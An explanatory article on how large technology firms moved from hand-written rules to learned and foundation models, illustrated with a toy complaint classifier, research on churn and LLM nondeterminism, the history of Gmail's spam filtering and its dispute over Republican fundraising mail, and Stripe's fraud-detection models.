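# How learned models replaced hand-written rules at large technology firms, and what that did to generality and predictability

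## Rules, learned models, and what "general" and "predictable" mean

Large technology firms run software that makes very many small decisions, such as whether an email is spam, whether a card payment is fraudulent or which web page best answers a query. For decades engineers wrote the logic behind these decisions by hand, as conditions, scores and thresholds. Software built this way is called a *rule-based system*. Since about 2012 the firms have moved much of the work to *learned models*, whose decisions depend on numbers (*weights*) that a computer fits to example data. Since 2024 they have increasingly turned to general-purpose models that can serve many products at once. The move to learned models has usually widened the range of inputs a system can handle, but it has also made many systems harder to predict, in some respects much more than in others.

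The appeal of learned models is easiest to see with a skill that people have but cannot spell out. In the lecture *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Norvig (2017), then Google's director of research, gave the example of recognising friends' faces. Norvig could not write down the steps but knew how to train a computer to do it from examples.

### One task, two systems

Take a shop that wants to sort customer messages into complaints, which staff must read the same day, and all other messages. An engineer could write three lines, which the software tries in order until one applies:

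1. If the message contains "refund", mark it as a complaint.
2. If the message contains "broken" or "damaged", mark it as a complaint.
3. Otherwise, mark it as other.

To build a learned model for the same job, the shop needs a few thousand old messages that staff have already labelled. It also needs *features*, a feature being one measured property of an input that a system uses. Here each feature is simply whether a certain word occurs. Every feature has a weight, and all weights start at zero. The training program takes a message, adds the weights of its words to a starting value, and turns the sum *s* into a probability of complaint with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It compares this probability with the label, counting a complaint as 1 and anything else as 0. Then it shifts the starting value, and the weight of each word present, by a small step times the gap. At the outset the probability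 is 0.5, so with a step of 0.1 a complaint containing "broken" raises that word's weight by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. After many passes through the messages the weights settle. Statisticians call the method logistic regression. Suppose it ends with these values:

| Starting value | "refund" | "broken" | "still" | "waiting" | "thanks" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +1.1 | −1.5 | 0 |

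A sum above zero means a probability above 0.5, and the model marks the message as a complaint.

One customer writes, "My refund arrived today, thanks." Line 1 of the rule list matches, so the message is flagged as a complaint. This is a *false positive*, a harmless item wrongly flagged. The learned model computes −1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, a probability of 0.21, and does not flag the message. Another customer writes, "I am still waiting for my parcel." No condition in the rule list matches, so the complaint goes unread. The learned model computes −1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 = +1.0, a probability of 0.73, and flags it. Nobody at the shop had thought about late parcels, but the model had learned its weights for "still" and "waiting" from the labelled messages.

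The rules sometimes do better than the learned model. Line 2 correctly identifies "Thanks, another broken kettle" as a complaint. The learned model scores it −1.0 + 1.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 and misses the sarcasm.

Rule lists in real use looked much like the shop's, only longer. Sebastiani's survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* reproduces a rule of the type used in Construe, a system that Carnegie Group built for the news agency Reuters. The rule files a story under wheat if the text contains "wheat" with "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes"; "bushels" with "export"; or "wheat" and "winter" without "soft". Construe's builders reported a score of 0.90 on a measure that balances missed stories against wrongly filed ones, higher than the best learned classifiers of the late 1990s. Sebastiani cautions that nobody had tested another classifier on the same stories, and that the stories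 may have been a favourable selection.

### Repairing a mistake

Suppose the shop wants to stop flagging customers who write to say their refund has arrived. An engineer changes line 1 to apply only when a message contains "refund" but not "thanks". This can affect only messages that contain both words, and the engineer can find and read all of them in the archive before the change goes live.

The learned model has no line that an engineer could edit to catch only the sarcastic kettle message. Raising the weight of "thanks" by hand would change the score of every message containing the word. So the shop collects a new batch of labelled messages, with more sarcastic ones, and retrains the model. The batch also happens to include cheerful notes from people "still waiting" for a new colour to come out. After retraining, the starting value is −1.2 and the weights are +1.0 for "refund", +2.1 for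 "broken", +0.6 for "still", +0.5 for "waiting" and −0.5 for "thanks". The kettle message now scores −1.2 + 2.1 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the model flags it. But the late parcel message, which shares no weighted word with the kettle message, now scores −1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the model no longer flags it as a complaint.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to describe the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all the weights together, so a shift in one input can alter the weight of every other. Adding or removing a feature, choosing different training data or adjusting the learning program's settings can have the same effect. Even a threshold that someone set by hand may be wrong after the next retraining. Norvig explained that this makes debugging harder, because an engineer can find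 the module in an ordinary program where good data goes in and bad data comes out, but a learned model has no such module. This drawback long made Google's search engineers reluctant to use a learned model for ranking.

Researchers measure how much retraining changes a model by *predictive churn*, the share of inputs on which the old and new models give different outputs. Average accuracy is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy replaced by one with 91%. If the new model keeps every right answer and gets another 1% of inputs right, the two differ on 1% of inputs. If it fixes all of the old model's errors (10%) and makes entirely new ones (9%), they differ on 19%.

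Measured churn can fall well inside that range. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) repeatedly trained small neural networks on random redraws of the same data, for nine chemistry datasets. Two retrainings differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. The training sets were small, from 304 to 4,658 examples, and a firm with millions of examples may well see less churn. Averaging five models, each trained on a different redraw, cut the disagreement by 40% to 54%.

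Updates to language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates that all raised average accuracy, and looked for questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model answered the blue whale, and its successor answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions in five of the updates each solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign, including the new model's confidence, identified the lost answers across all tasks and updates. The models were modest in size, so the rates may differ for the largest ones.

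Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to good practice at Google, advises engineers to run the old and new models on the same sample of inputs before launch and look at where the results differ. This catches only the changes that appear in the sample, whereas an engineer who edits a rule can tell from its text every input the edit can affect.

### The middle ground

Most real systems fall between the shop's three lines and a model that learns everything from data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes a history in which people specified less at each step and left more to training.

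Learned models spread through AI research from the 1990s, but for language and images, experts still had to write code that turned raw data into useful features. Such features are *hand-engineered*, meaning that a person chose and defined them. A spam filter might use the age of the sender's domain, and the shop might count exclamation marks or the days since an order. The computer then learns only how much weight to give each feature.

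*Deep-learning models* removed much of that work. They consist of many layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each compute a weighted sum and pass the result on, and they learn their own features from raw input such as the pixels of a photo. In Norvig's account of image systems around 2012, the lowest layer detects lines, the next combines them into eyes and noses, and a higher one responds to whole faces. Such a model represents each item as an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. In the shop's case, "my parcel never came" and "where is my delivery?" could lie close together even though the only word they share is "my".

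A *foundation model* is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that others use for many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from the end of 2018. A *large language model* (LLM) is a foundation model trained mainly on text, which can follow instructions. With an LLM, the shop needs no labelled messages and can instead write, "Mark this message as a complaint if the customer is unhappy with us." This instruction reads like a rule, but the software does not execute it like one, because billions of weights determine how the model interprets "unhappy".

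| Kind of system | What people specify | What training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Conditions, scores, thresholds | Nothing |
| Learned weights on hand-engineered features | The features and the labelled examples | How much each feature counts |
| Deep-learning model | The layout of the network and the examples | The features as well as the weights |
| Foundation model | The broad training data, then an instruction or a few examples for each task | Features, weights and abilities that serve many tasks |

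Firms also build *hybrid systems*, in which written rules and learned models each make part of the decision. Zinkevich recommends this for cases that are already clear. For example, if a spam filter has a list of blocked senders, the engineer should block them instead of training a model to rediscover the list.

### Two kinds of generality

*Generality* can mean how well a system handles inputs that nobody planned for, such as the late parcel, which the learned model handled better than the rules did. But the model may do worse if the shop starts selling to teenagers who write in slang, because the words it relies on may hardly occur. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a *distribution shift*. Norvig thought that image systems owed much of their success to people taking nearly identical pictures, and that a model might have learned nothing about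 the vast number of possible images in between.

"General" can also mean how many different tasks one system can do. By this measure the shop's weights are as narrow as its rules, since neither can translate a message or draft a reply. The learning method, however, does transfer. Sebastiani explains that moving a rule-based classifier to a new set of categories requires new experts and starting again, while the same learning program needs only new labelled documents. With a foundation model, the trained model itself also transfers between tasks, but Bommasani and colleagues stress the risk that every product built on it inherits its defects.

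### Four kinds of predictability

*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance what a system will do with an input, how often it will err, and in what way. A system can be predictable in one of these three respects but not the others. Repeatability, which people often confuse with predictability, is a fourth, separate property.

Anyone can read the shop's three lines and say what will happen to a given message. A person can also add up the small model's five weights and starting value by hand, so it is still an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Nobody can do the same sum by hand for a network with billions of weights.

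Builders of a learned model routinely hold back some labelled examples and test the model on them. This gives a good estimate of how often the model will fail, as long as later data resembles the test examples. Zinkevich advises testing on data collected after the training data, so a model trained on data up to 5 January should be tested on data from 6 January onwards. A rule list needs the same kind of test, because nobody can tell from reading a rule how often customers will phrase things in a way it misses.

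Two systems with the same error rate can still differ in how they fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average score of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a passenger can plan around either. In others the failures follow no simple pattern. The paper also distinguishes foreseeing a failure from explaining it afterwards. Foresight lets someone avoid using a system on the cases it will get wrong. But learned models can fail in ways that no one would guess. Norvig showed an image-captioning system that described a horse in purple pyjamas as a couple of giraffes. Experience with a system does not necessarily make its failures easier to foresee. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which people's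 forecasts of AI performance became less reliable as the systems grew more capable, though it also describes work in which one model learns to predict whether another will succeed on individual inputs.

*Repeatability* means giving the same output whenever the same input comes in. The shop's weights are repeatable, and so is a fixed neural network if the computer does the arithmetic in the same order each time. LLM services often aren't, partly because they are usually designed to pick each next word with some randomness, set by a number called the temperature. But answers vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1, so the order of additions affects the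 result. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. Occasionally the tiny difference in rounding changes which word the model picks, which can change the words after it too.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, reports that the company got 80 different answers from 1,000 identical requests. Software that fixes the order of additions reduced this to one answer, but it also cut the number of requests a server could handle by roughly a third, and commercial services still did not guarantee repeatability. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) accordingly treats exact repeatability as a solvable engineering problem. Solving it would not make the answers easier to predict. A repeatable image classifier that mistakes the horse for a pair of giraffes will make the same mistake every time. Sheng and Lu ran every model at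 temperature zero to get reproducible answers, and still no single warning sign predicted which answers would be lost.

### Why the firms moved

Data was one reason for the shift to learned models. Norvig described a program that decides whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverbank or a money bank by counting which words tend to appear nearby. With a million words of text it was right 80% to 85% of the time. With a billion or so it approached 95% to 97%, and adding text improved it more than using a cleverer algorithm did. Large internet firms had the text, and their users supplied labels for free whenever they clicked a link or reported spam. Another reason was that processors for training networks were getting faster and cheaper.

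Rules also become harder to maintain as they multiply. Three lines have three pairs that might overlap or conflict; 2,000 lines have 1,999,000. Each edit still affects only the messages it matches, but an engineer can no longer easily tell which other lines match those messages. Zinkevich tells Google's engineers not to be afraid of launching a product without machine learning, and reckons that where a learned model would bring a 100% improvement, a simple heuristic (a rule of thumb in code) gets halfway there. Once a heuristic becomes complex, Zinkevich calls it "unmaintainable" and advises a team with data and a clear aim to switch to a learned model, which Zinkevich considers easier to update. The guide doesn't give a number of rules at which to switch.

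Sculley and colleagues, also at Google, were less optimistic, having found learned systems quick to build but hard to maintain. They imagine a model that uses both old and new product numbers as features. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model makes errors on products for which it still relied on them. The two views are compatible, since retraining makes it easy to keep up with a changing world even though entanglement makes it hard to change one thing without affecting the rest.

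In the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and eventually a method that relied on more computation overtook them. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course some 20 years later, statistical methods won out in speech recognition, and deep learning displaced hand-designed features in vision. Performance is easy to score in all four fields, and Sutton ranks methods by performance alone. He does not consider whether anyone could foresee a system's mistakes, which also matters to a firm that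 blocks payments or filters mail.

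## Spam filtering: from keyword scores to Gmail's neural networks

Spam filters moved from written rules to learned models early, around 2000. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described commercial products that let users write their own rules for junk mail. Users had to keep retuning the rules as the junk changed, and a rule usually gave a yes or no, with no degree of confidence.

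Filters such as SpamAssassin, a free program, added up points from many rules instead of blocking a message for breaking one. Suppose a filter gives 2 points for "free" in the subject line, 1.5 for a subject all in capitals and 1 for a missing recipient address, and sends anything that reaches 4 to the spam folder. A message headed "FREE PRIZE" with no recipient address scores 4.5 and is caught. But a spammer who has a copy of the rules can test messages against them before sending them. The same message headed "Fr3e prize" scores 1 and gets through. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) lists spellings that spammers used, including "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe".

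In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months on hand-written filters. The first rules worked well. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more real mail, which Graham estimated most users mind about ten times as much as seeing spam. Graham also objected that nobody knows what a spam score means, including the filter's developer, who has to decide how many points a word like "sex" deserves.

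### A probability from word counts

The method that Sahami and colleagues and later Graham used is called *naive Bayes*. It replaces the points with frequencies counted in mail that people have already sorted. Write S for "the message is spam", L for "the message is legitimate" and w for the words in it. Bayes' theorem gives

P(S | w) = P(w | S) × P(S) / P(w).

The difficult term is P(w | S), the share of spam that contains this combination of words, because most combinations never occur in the sorted mail. Naive Bayes assumes that, within spam, the presence of one word has no bearing on the presence of another, and likewise within legitimate mail. Then P(w | S) is just the product of the separate word frequencies. Dividing the formula for spam by the one for legitimate mail removes P(w) and leaves the odds that the message is spam:

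P(S | w) / P(L | w) = P(S) / P(L) × P(w₁ | S) / P(w₁ | L) × P(w₂ | S) / P(w₂ | L) × …

Take a message that reads "free prize tonight", and suppose the sorted mail has these counts:

| Word | Found in, of 1,000 spam messages | Found in, of 1,000 legitimate messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| prize | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| tonight | 10 | 80 | 1/8 |

If half of all mail is spam, the odds start at 1. The three words bring them to 1 × 8 × 20 × 1/8 = 20, a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95.

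Anyone can see how each word affected the result. "Prize" multiplied the odds by 20, and "tonight" divided them by 8. Without "tonight" the probability would have been 0.994. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into weights that can be added, here +2.08, +3.00 and −2.08. Putting their sum into the formula from the shop's complaint model gives 0.95 again. Each of these weights comes from counting one word, whereas the shop's training program set all its weights together. A new batch of sorted mail therefore changes the weights of the words it contains and barely affects the others.

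The independence assumption is false. "Free" and "prize" tend to appear in the same messages, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice, and its probabilities are too extreme. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the exact values, but they found that a strict cut-off still worked, and their filter flagged a message only above 99.9%. Taken literally, that cut-off suits someone who thinks losing a real message is 999 times as bad as seeing a spam. With that cut-off, the filter would deliver "free prize tonight". Graham set the cut-off at 0.9 but doubled every count from legitimate mail, which halves each ratio. The odds for the example drop to 4 × 10 × 1/16 = 2.5, a probability of 0.71, so Graham's filter would deliver it too.

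### How the first learned filters did

Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. Adding about 35 phrases such as "FREE!" made little difference, but adding about 20 other hand-engineered features, such as the type of the sender's domain and whether the message had an attachment, raised the two figures to 98.3% and 100%. The team thought of most of these features in one short meeting. Many of the phrases came from an existing set of rules, so the learned filter used some of the rule-writers' knowledge, though it easily outperformed the rules themselves.

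The filter did worse on a week of one user's incoming mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged three of the other 177, so its precision fell from 100% to 92%. The legitimate mail in the first test came from saved folders, whereas a live inbox also contains messages that people read once and delete, so this was a small distribution shift. None of the three mistakes mattered much. One was a real spam message that someone had forwarded with a comment, and two were news stories.

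Although the team could read every weight, they could not reliably predict how a change would affect the filter. They expected it to improve if they labelled pornographic junk separately from other junk. Instead, the share of junk it caught fell from 94.2% to 77.0%, partly because the filter now had fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

*Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), by Graham, credits two 1998 papers as the first on Bayesian spam filtering. Graham trained his own filter on about 4,000 spams and 4,000 real messages. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no real mail. These figures describe one programmer's inbox, in which "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was a near-perfect sign of a real message. For that reason, Graham thought every user should have a personal filter. No rule-writer had thought to look for "ff0000", the web code for bright red, but in the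 filter's counts it was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

### How spammers adapted

Graham hoped that Bayesian filters would keep up with spammers by themselves. If a spammer replaces a letter with a digit, the new spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word was, because honest senders never use it. But the new spelling has to appear several times before this happens. Graham gave a word with no history a spam probability of 0.4, slightly on the innocent side, so each new misspelling works for a while.

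Spammers can also get past the filter by pasting in ordinary text that contains innocent words. One spam got past Graham's filter by chance because it contained "perl", "python" and the surname of a friend. In the worked example, adding just one more word like "tonight" would cut the odds from 20 to 2.5. Spammers can also send a message that consists of a single picture, which has no words for the filter to count.

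Spammers, like payment fraudsters, watch what gets through and change their behaviour, so a filter that scored well last year may do badly on this year's spam. Graham predicted that filters would eventually limit spammers to little more than a friendly line and a link.

### Gmail from 2015 to 2026

According to Google, Gmail's spam filter had used machine learning from the beginning. Google (2015) announced that it had added a neural network to catch "especially sneaky spam", meaning messages that could pass for wanted mail. The filter also began to reflect individual preferences, so a newsletter could reach one person's inbox and another's spam folder. This helped users, but senders could no longer expect a message to be filtered the same way for everyone.

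*Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) described new models built with TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for machine learning. They caught image-based messages, messages with hidden content, and mail from newly created domains that hid a little spam among legitimate traffic. Older methods struggle with new domains because no user has yet reported them and no blocklist contains them. The new models combined many of the thousands of signals in an email. Kumaran wrote that they "complement existing ML and rules-based protections".

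The next change dealt with disguised spelling. Many text models look up each word in a fixed vocabulary, so "V1agra" either has no entry or breaks into meaningless pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that works from characters instead. It represents up to 16 characters per word, each as 24 binary digits, and a small neural network compresses the resulting 384 digits into an embedding of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, most with deliberate typos, to place versions of the same word close together and different words far apart. The encoder can therefore place a misspelling that was not in its training data near the original word, whereas naive Bayes would have needed spam reports first. In tests with typos in 20% of the words, models using the encoder were up to 15% more resilient than those using older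 methods.

Google (2023) reported that adding RETVec to Gmail's spam classifier improved detection, produced fewer false positives and cut the model's time on Google's specialised chips by 83%. It also said that the encoder helps to counter look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and keyword stuffing. However, the encoder's 256 numbers are unlabelled, so an engineer cannot pick out one that stands for "prize".

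In 2024 Google added an LLM trained on phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), malware and spam. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that the LLM reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Google introduced another model just before Black Friday. When the other defences flag a risky message, this model weighs hundreds of signals and picks the protection to apply.

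| Year | What Google added | What it was meant to catch | Reported effect on detection | Reported effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Neural network | Spam that resembles wanted mail | No change given; spam under 0.1% of the average inbox | No change given; under 0.05% of wanted mail lands in spam |
| 2019 | TensorFlow models | Image-only mail, hidden content, new domains | About 100 million more messages blocked a day | No figure |
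| 2023 | RETVec encoder | Disguised spelling, invisible characters | Detection rate up 38% | Down 19.4% |
| 2024 | LLM | Phishing, malware and spam | 20% more spam blocked | No figure |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be plotted as one curve. Google said in 2019 that it already blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and gave the same figure in 2024. If the extra 100 million messages all came from the missed 0.1%, Gmail must have been receiving over 100 billion bad messages a day, or about 67 for each of its 1.5 billion users. The 38% gain cannot describe Gmail as a whole, because a rate that rises by 38% of its old value must have started at 72% or less. The figure probably describes the text classifier alone, or a harder set of messages.

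Wen also reported that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before, even though email traffic had surged. This is better evidence of what reached people, but it reflects the combined effect of all the year's new features and depends on users noticing scams. Somebody waiting for a job offer cares most about how much wanted mail goes missing, and the only absolute figure for that in these announcements dates from 2015.

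Spammers also have language models. OODA Loop (2024) quoted Google as seeing "a spike in higher quality phishing at scale" because of generative AI. Well-written phishing lacks the odd spellings that gave earlier spam away. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group, alleging that it had used Google's own AI, Gemini, to help build spam messages (Claims Journal, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, 2026).

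Gmail in 2026 still combines learned filters with written rules for senders, which Google lists in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Messages must pass SPF and DKIM, two checks on whether mail really comes from the domain it names, and must travel over an encrypted connection. A sender that fails these checks can expect Gmail to reject its messages or put them in the spam folder. A sender whose spam rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems.

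### The dispute over political mail

American campaigns raise much of their money by mass email, and Republicans have complained for years that Gmail hides their emails. In October 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google. Its complaint cited a North Carolina State University study in which Gmail flagged around 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of Democratic ones (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*). The same study found that other email services flagged more Democratic mail. The technology writer Mike Masnick, quoted by the security journalist Krebs (2025), accused Republicans of ignoring that result.

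The argument resumed in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory told Google that Gmail was flagging messages with links to WinRed, the party's fundraising platform. Messages linking to ActBlue, which Democrats use, arrived normally. Google's support team took weeks to confirm that its system treated WinRed links as suspicious.

In a letter dated 28 August, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned Google's parent company, Alphabet, that it might be breaking consumer protection law (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Ferguson argued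 that consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose, and that "partisan treatment of comparable messages" could be both deceptive and unfair. He relied on press reports, comments sent to the FTC and pending litigation, and offered no tests of the filter. Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders regardless of political ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

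Google was describing how it applies the filter and Ferguson was describing the results, so both could be right about the facts they cite. A filter that doesn't use party as a feature can still flag one party's mail more often if the parties send mail differently. Krebs found evidence that they do. The Estonian firm Koli-Lõks runs *spamtraps*, which are addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so mail sent to them suggests that the sender scraped or bought its list. WinRed's messages reached these traps far more often than ActBlue's. The chief executive of SURBL, a Dutch company that keeps a widely used blocklist, said that its own traps showed the same pattern and that the company did not care whether mail was political.

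The dispute is therefore about what makes two messages "comparable". A WinRed appeal and an ActBlue appeal may read almost alike, but a filter also uses information about how the sender obtained its addresses and how recipients react. In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, the law professor Goldman (2026) thinks it possible, even likely, that Republican mail triggered filters because it resembled spam, and does not find the evidence of partisan design credible. The spamtrap data support that view for the summer of 2025, but they do not show how much of the difference in Gmail came from sending habits.

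An appeals court ended the Republican suit in January 2026 on other grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports the court's holding that Google is not a "common carrier" like an airline or a taxi service.

Spam filtering may affect large sums of money. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods of heavy filtering in 2025. In the summer period, first-time WinRed donations fell 75% below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Because donations fell at three competing services, the cause is more likely to be something they had in common, such as a shared blocklist or the senders' own behaviour, than a decision at Google.

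### What Google can say about a blocked message

A recipient could see why Graham's filter had blocked an email by looking at the fifteen words it used and their probabilities. For one actual spam, the words included "madam" and "promotion" at 0.99 and "shortest" at 0.05, and the combined score was 0.9027, just over the cut-off.

Google's public explanations are much more general. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran lists the kinds of signal the filters use: the sender's internet address and domain, whether the sender has authenticated its mail, and what users do with the messages. Large senders can also use Google's free Postmaster Tools to see their spam reports, reputation and delivery errors. From these they can learn that something is wrong, and roughly where, but not how much each signal contributed to the filter's decision on a particular message.

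The part of the WinRed case that people managed to trace was a blocklist. Barrabi (2025), in *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’*, reported that WinRed's domain was on SURBL's blocklist, which Gmail used. WinRed complained to SURBL, which agreed on 20 August to remove it, and by mid-September Google had stopped using SURBL. A domain is either on a blocklist or not, so a sender can check for a listing and contest it. But a Google spokesperson called SURBL "one signal" among hundreds and named users' own spam reports as the main one, so it is unclear whether the listing alone had sent the mail to spam.

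Google could find out whether the SURBL signal changed a verdict by running the same messages through the filter with and without it. This test works even when nobody can follow the filter's arithmetic, but it would not settle whether the verdict was fair. A firm also has reason to keep the results private. Graham asked how well spammers could get past any filter "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing", and a detailed reason for every blocked message would teach them a good deal about how the filter works.

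For political senders, Google has instead added a written rule. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that since 8 September 2026, registered campaigns and committees that pass an identity check can become verified senders. Verified status makes it easier for their mail to get past the spam filters, but they break the programme's policy if users mark more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days. A campaign that sends 100,000 emails in that period can work out that its limit is 300 complaints. Users may end up with fuller inboxes. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Google had created "a VIP lane for campaigns".

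## Payment fraud: from threshold rules to one model of all payments

A firm that processes card payments has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person paying is the card's owner. The simplest automatic defence is a threshold rule, which counts recent events and acts when the count reaches a limit. For example, a shop might refuse a payment if the card has already been used for three purchases in the past ten minutes. Anyone who has read the rule can predict what it will do. It refuses the fourth ticket when a parent buys cinema tickets one at a time in quick succession, and it never stops a thief who buys something every four minutes. Payment firms still offer such rules. *Create risk rules and lists*, a guide from Checkout.com, includes a condition that matches any card with more than one declined payment in 30 days.

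Card issuers moved beyond threshold rules long before deep learning. In 1992 the American company HNC Software launched Falcon, which scored card transactions with a neural network. People still chose the features, but the network learned its weights from data.

### Stripe's hand-engineered features

Stripe handles payments for online businesses and calls its fraud system Radar. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar started with simple models such as logistic regression, the method behind the shop's complaint model, and later moved to deep neural networks. By 2023 it assessed more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds.

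One feature was the number of cards previously used from the buyer's internet address. The Next Web (2018) described another, the time a signal takes to travel from Stripe to the buyer and back, which can reveal that the buyer is connecting through a proxy server. Engineers found new features by reconstructing past attacks and looking for patterns, such as throwaway email addresses. They could not always tell which features would help. One that recorded whether a business was currently under attack added less than they expected, because the model already detected the pattern through other features.

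Until mid-2022, Radar combined a neural network with XGBoost, a program that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of thresholds, set by training rather than by hand. Simply removing the trees would have cut *recall*, the share of fraud that a system catches, by 1.5%. Stripe removed them and redesigned the network to make up the loss, and training time fell by over 85%, to less than two hours. Fast retraining helps because fraudsters keep changing their methods. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that retraining the same model on newer data raises recall by up to half a percentage point a month.

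### Turning payments into embeddings

In May 2025 Stripe announced a foundation model for payments, trained on tens of billions of transactions. Until then the company had used separate models for fraud, bank approvals and other tasks. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, explained how the new model works in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

The first version learned in two stages. In the first stage, the training program hid parts of the payment data and the model had to fill them in from the rest. For instance, it might have to work out the type of shop from the amount, the card and the card's other recent purchases. This stage needs no fraud labels, which is useful because a cardholder may take months to notice and dispute a strange charge. The second stage adjusted the embeddings so that similar payments lay close together and odd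 ones lay apart.

The input includes recent activity by the card, the device and the merchant, covering the last few minutes or the last few payments. Sands gave the example of a card used in Boston, which is suspicious only if its owner has just used it at home in Palo Alto and usually buys quite different things. A single shop could rarely see this history, but 92% of cards new to a merchant have already been used with another Stripe merchant.

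Stripe's engineers can add the embeddings as features to any of the company's hundreds of older models, or train a small new model on top of the embeddings. Sands said building a new model had become "a weekend project, not a quarter project". Some of the older models, which engineers had been refining for years, gained nothing from the embeddings.

### From 59% to 97%

Stripe's best-known use of the model is against *card testing*, in which thieves make small charges to find out which stolen cards work. Sands described a few hundred charges of 30 or 50 cents hidden among hundreds of thousands of legitimate ones at a large retailer. The ten-minute rule would miss the fraudulent charges if the thieves used each card only once.

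Stripe therefore has a second model that reads sequences of embeddings. In one of Sands's examples, 200 almost identical requests came in about 40 seconds apart through changing proxy servers. Each looked harmless by itself, but their embeddings formed a tight cluster, which Stripe could block.

Sands said that detection of card testing at large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. In its announcement, Stripe advertised a 64% improvement, which is the 38-point increase relative to the original 59%. The share that Stripe missed fell by 93%, from 41% to 3%. Stripe also said that earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, but that figure measures the amount of card testing, so it can't be compared with the 64% rise in the detection rate.

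The announcement does not give a false-positive rate, which matters because a system can always catch more fraud by blocking more payments. Stripe has addressed false positives for other products. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports Stripe's statement that a 2018 update cut fraud by over 25% without raising the false-positive rate. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* makes a similar statement about models tailored to individual businesses, which catch at least 15% more fraud.

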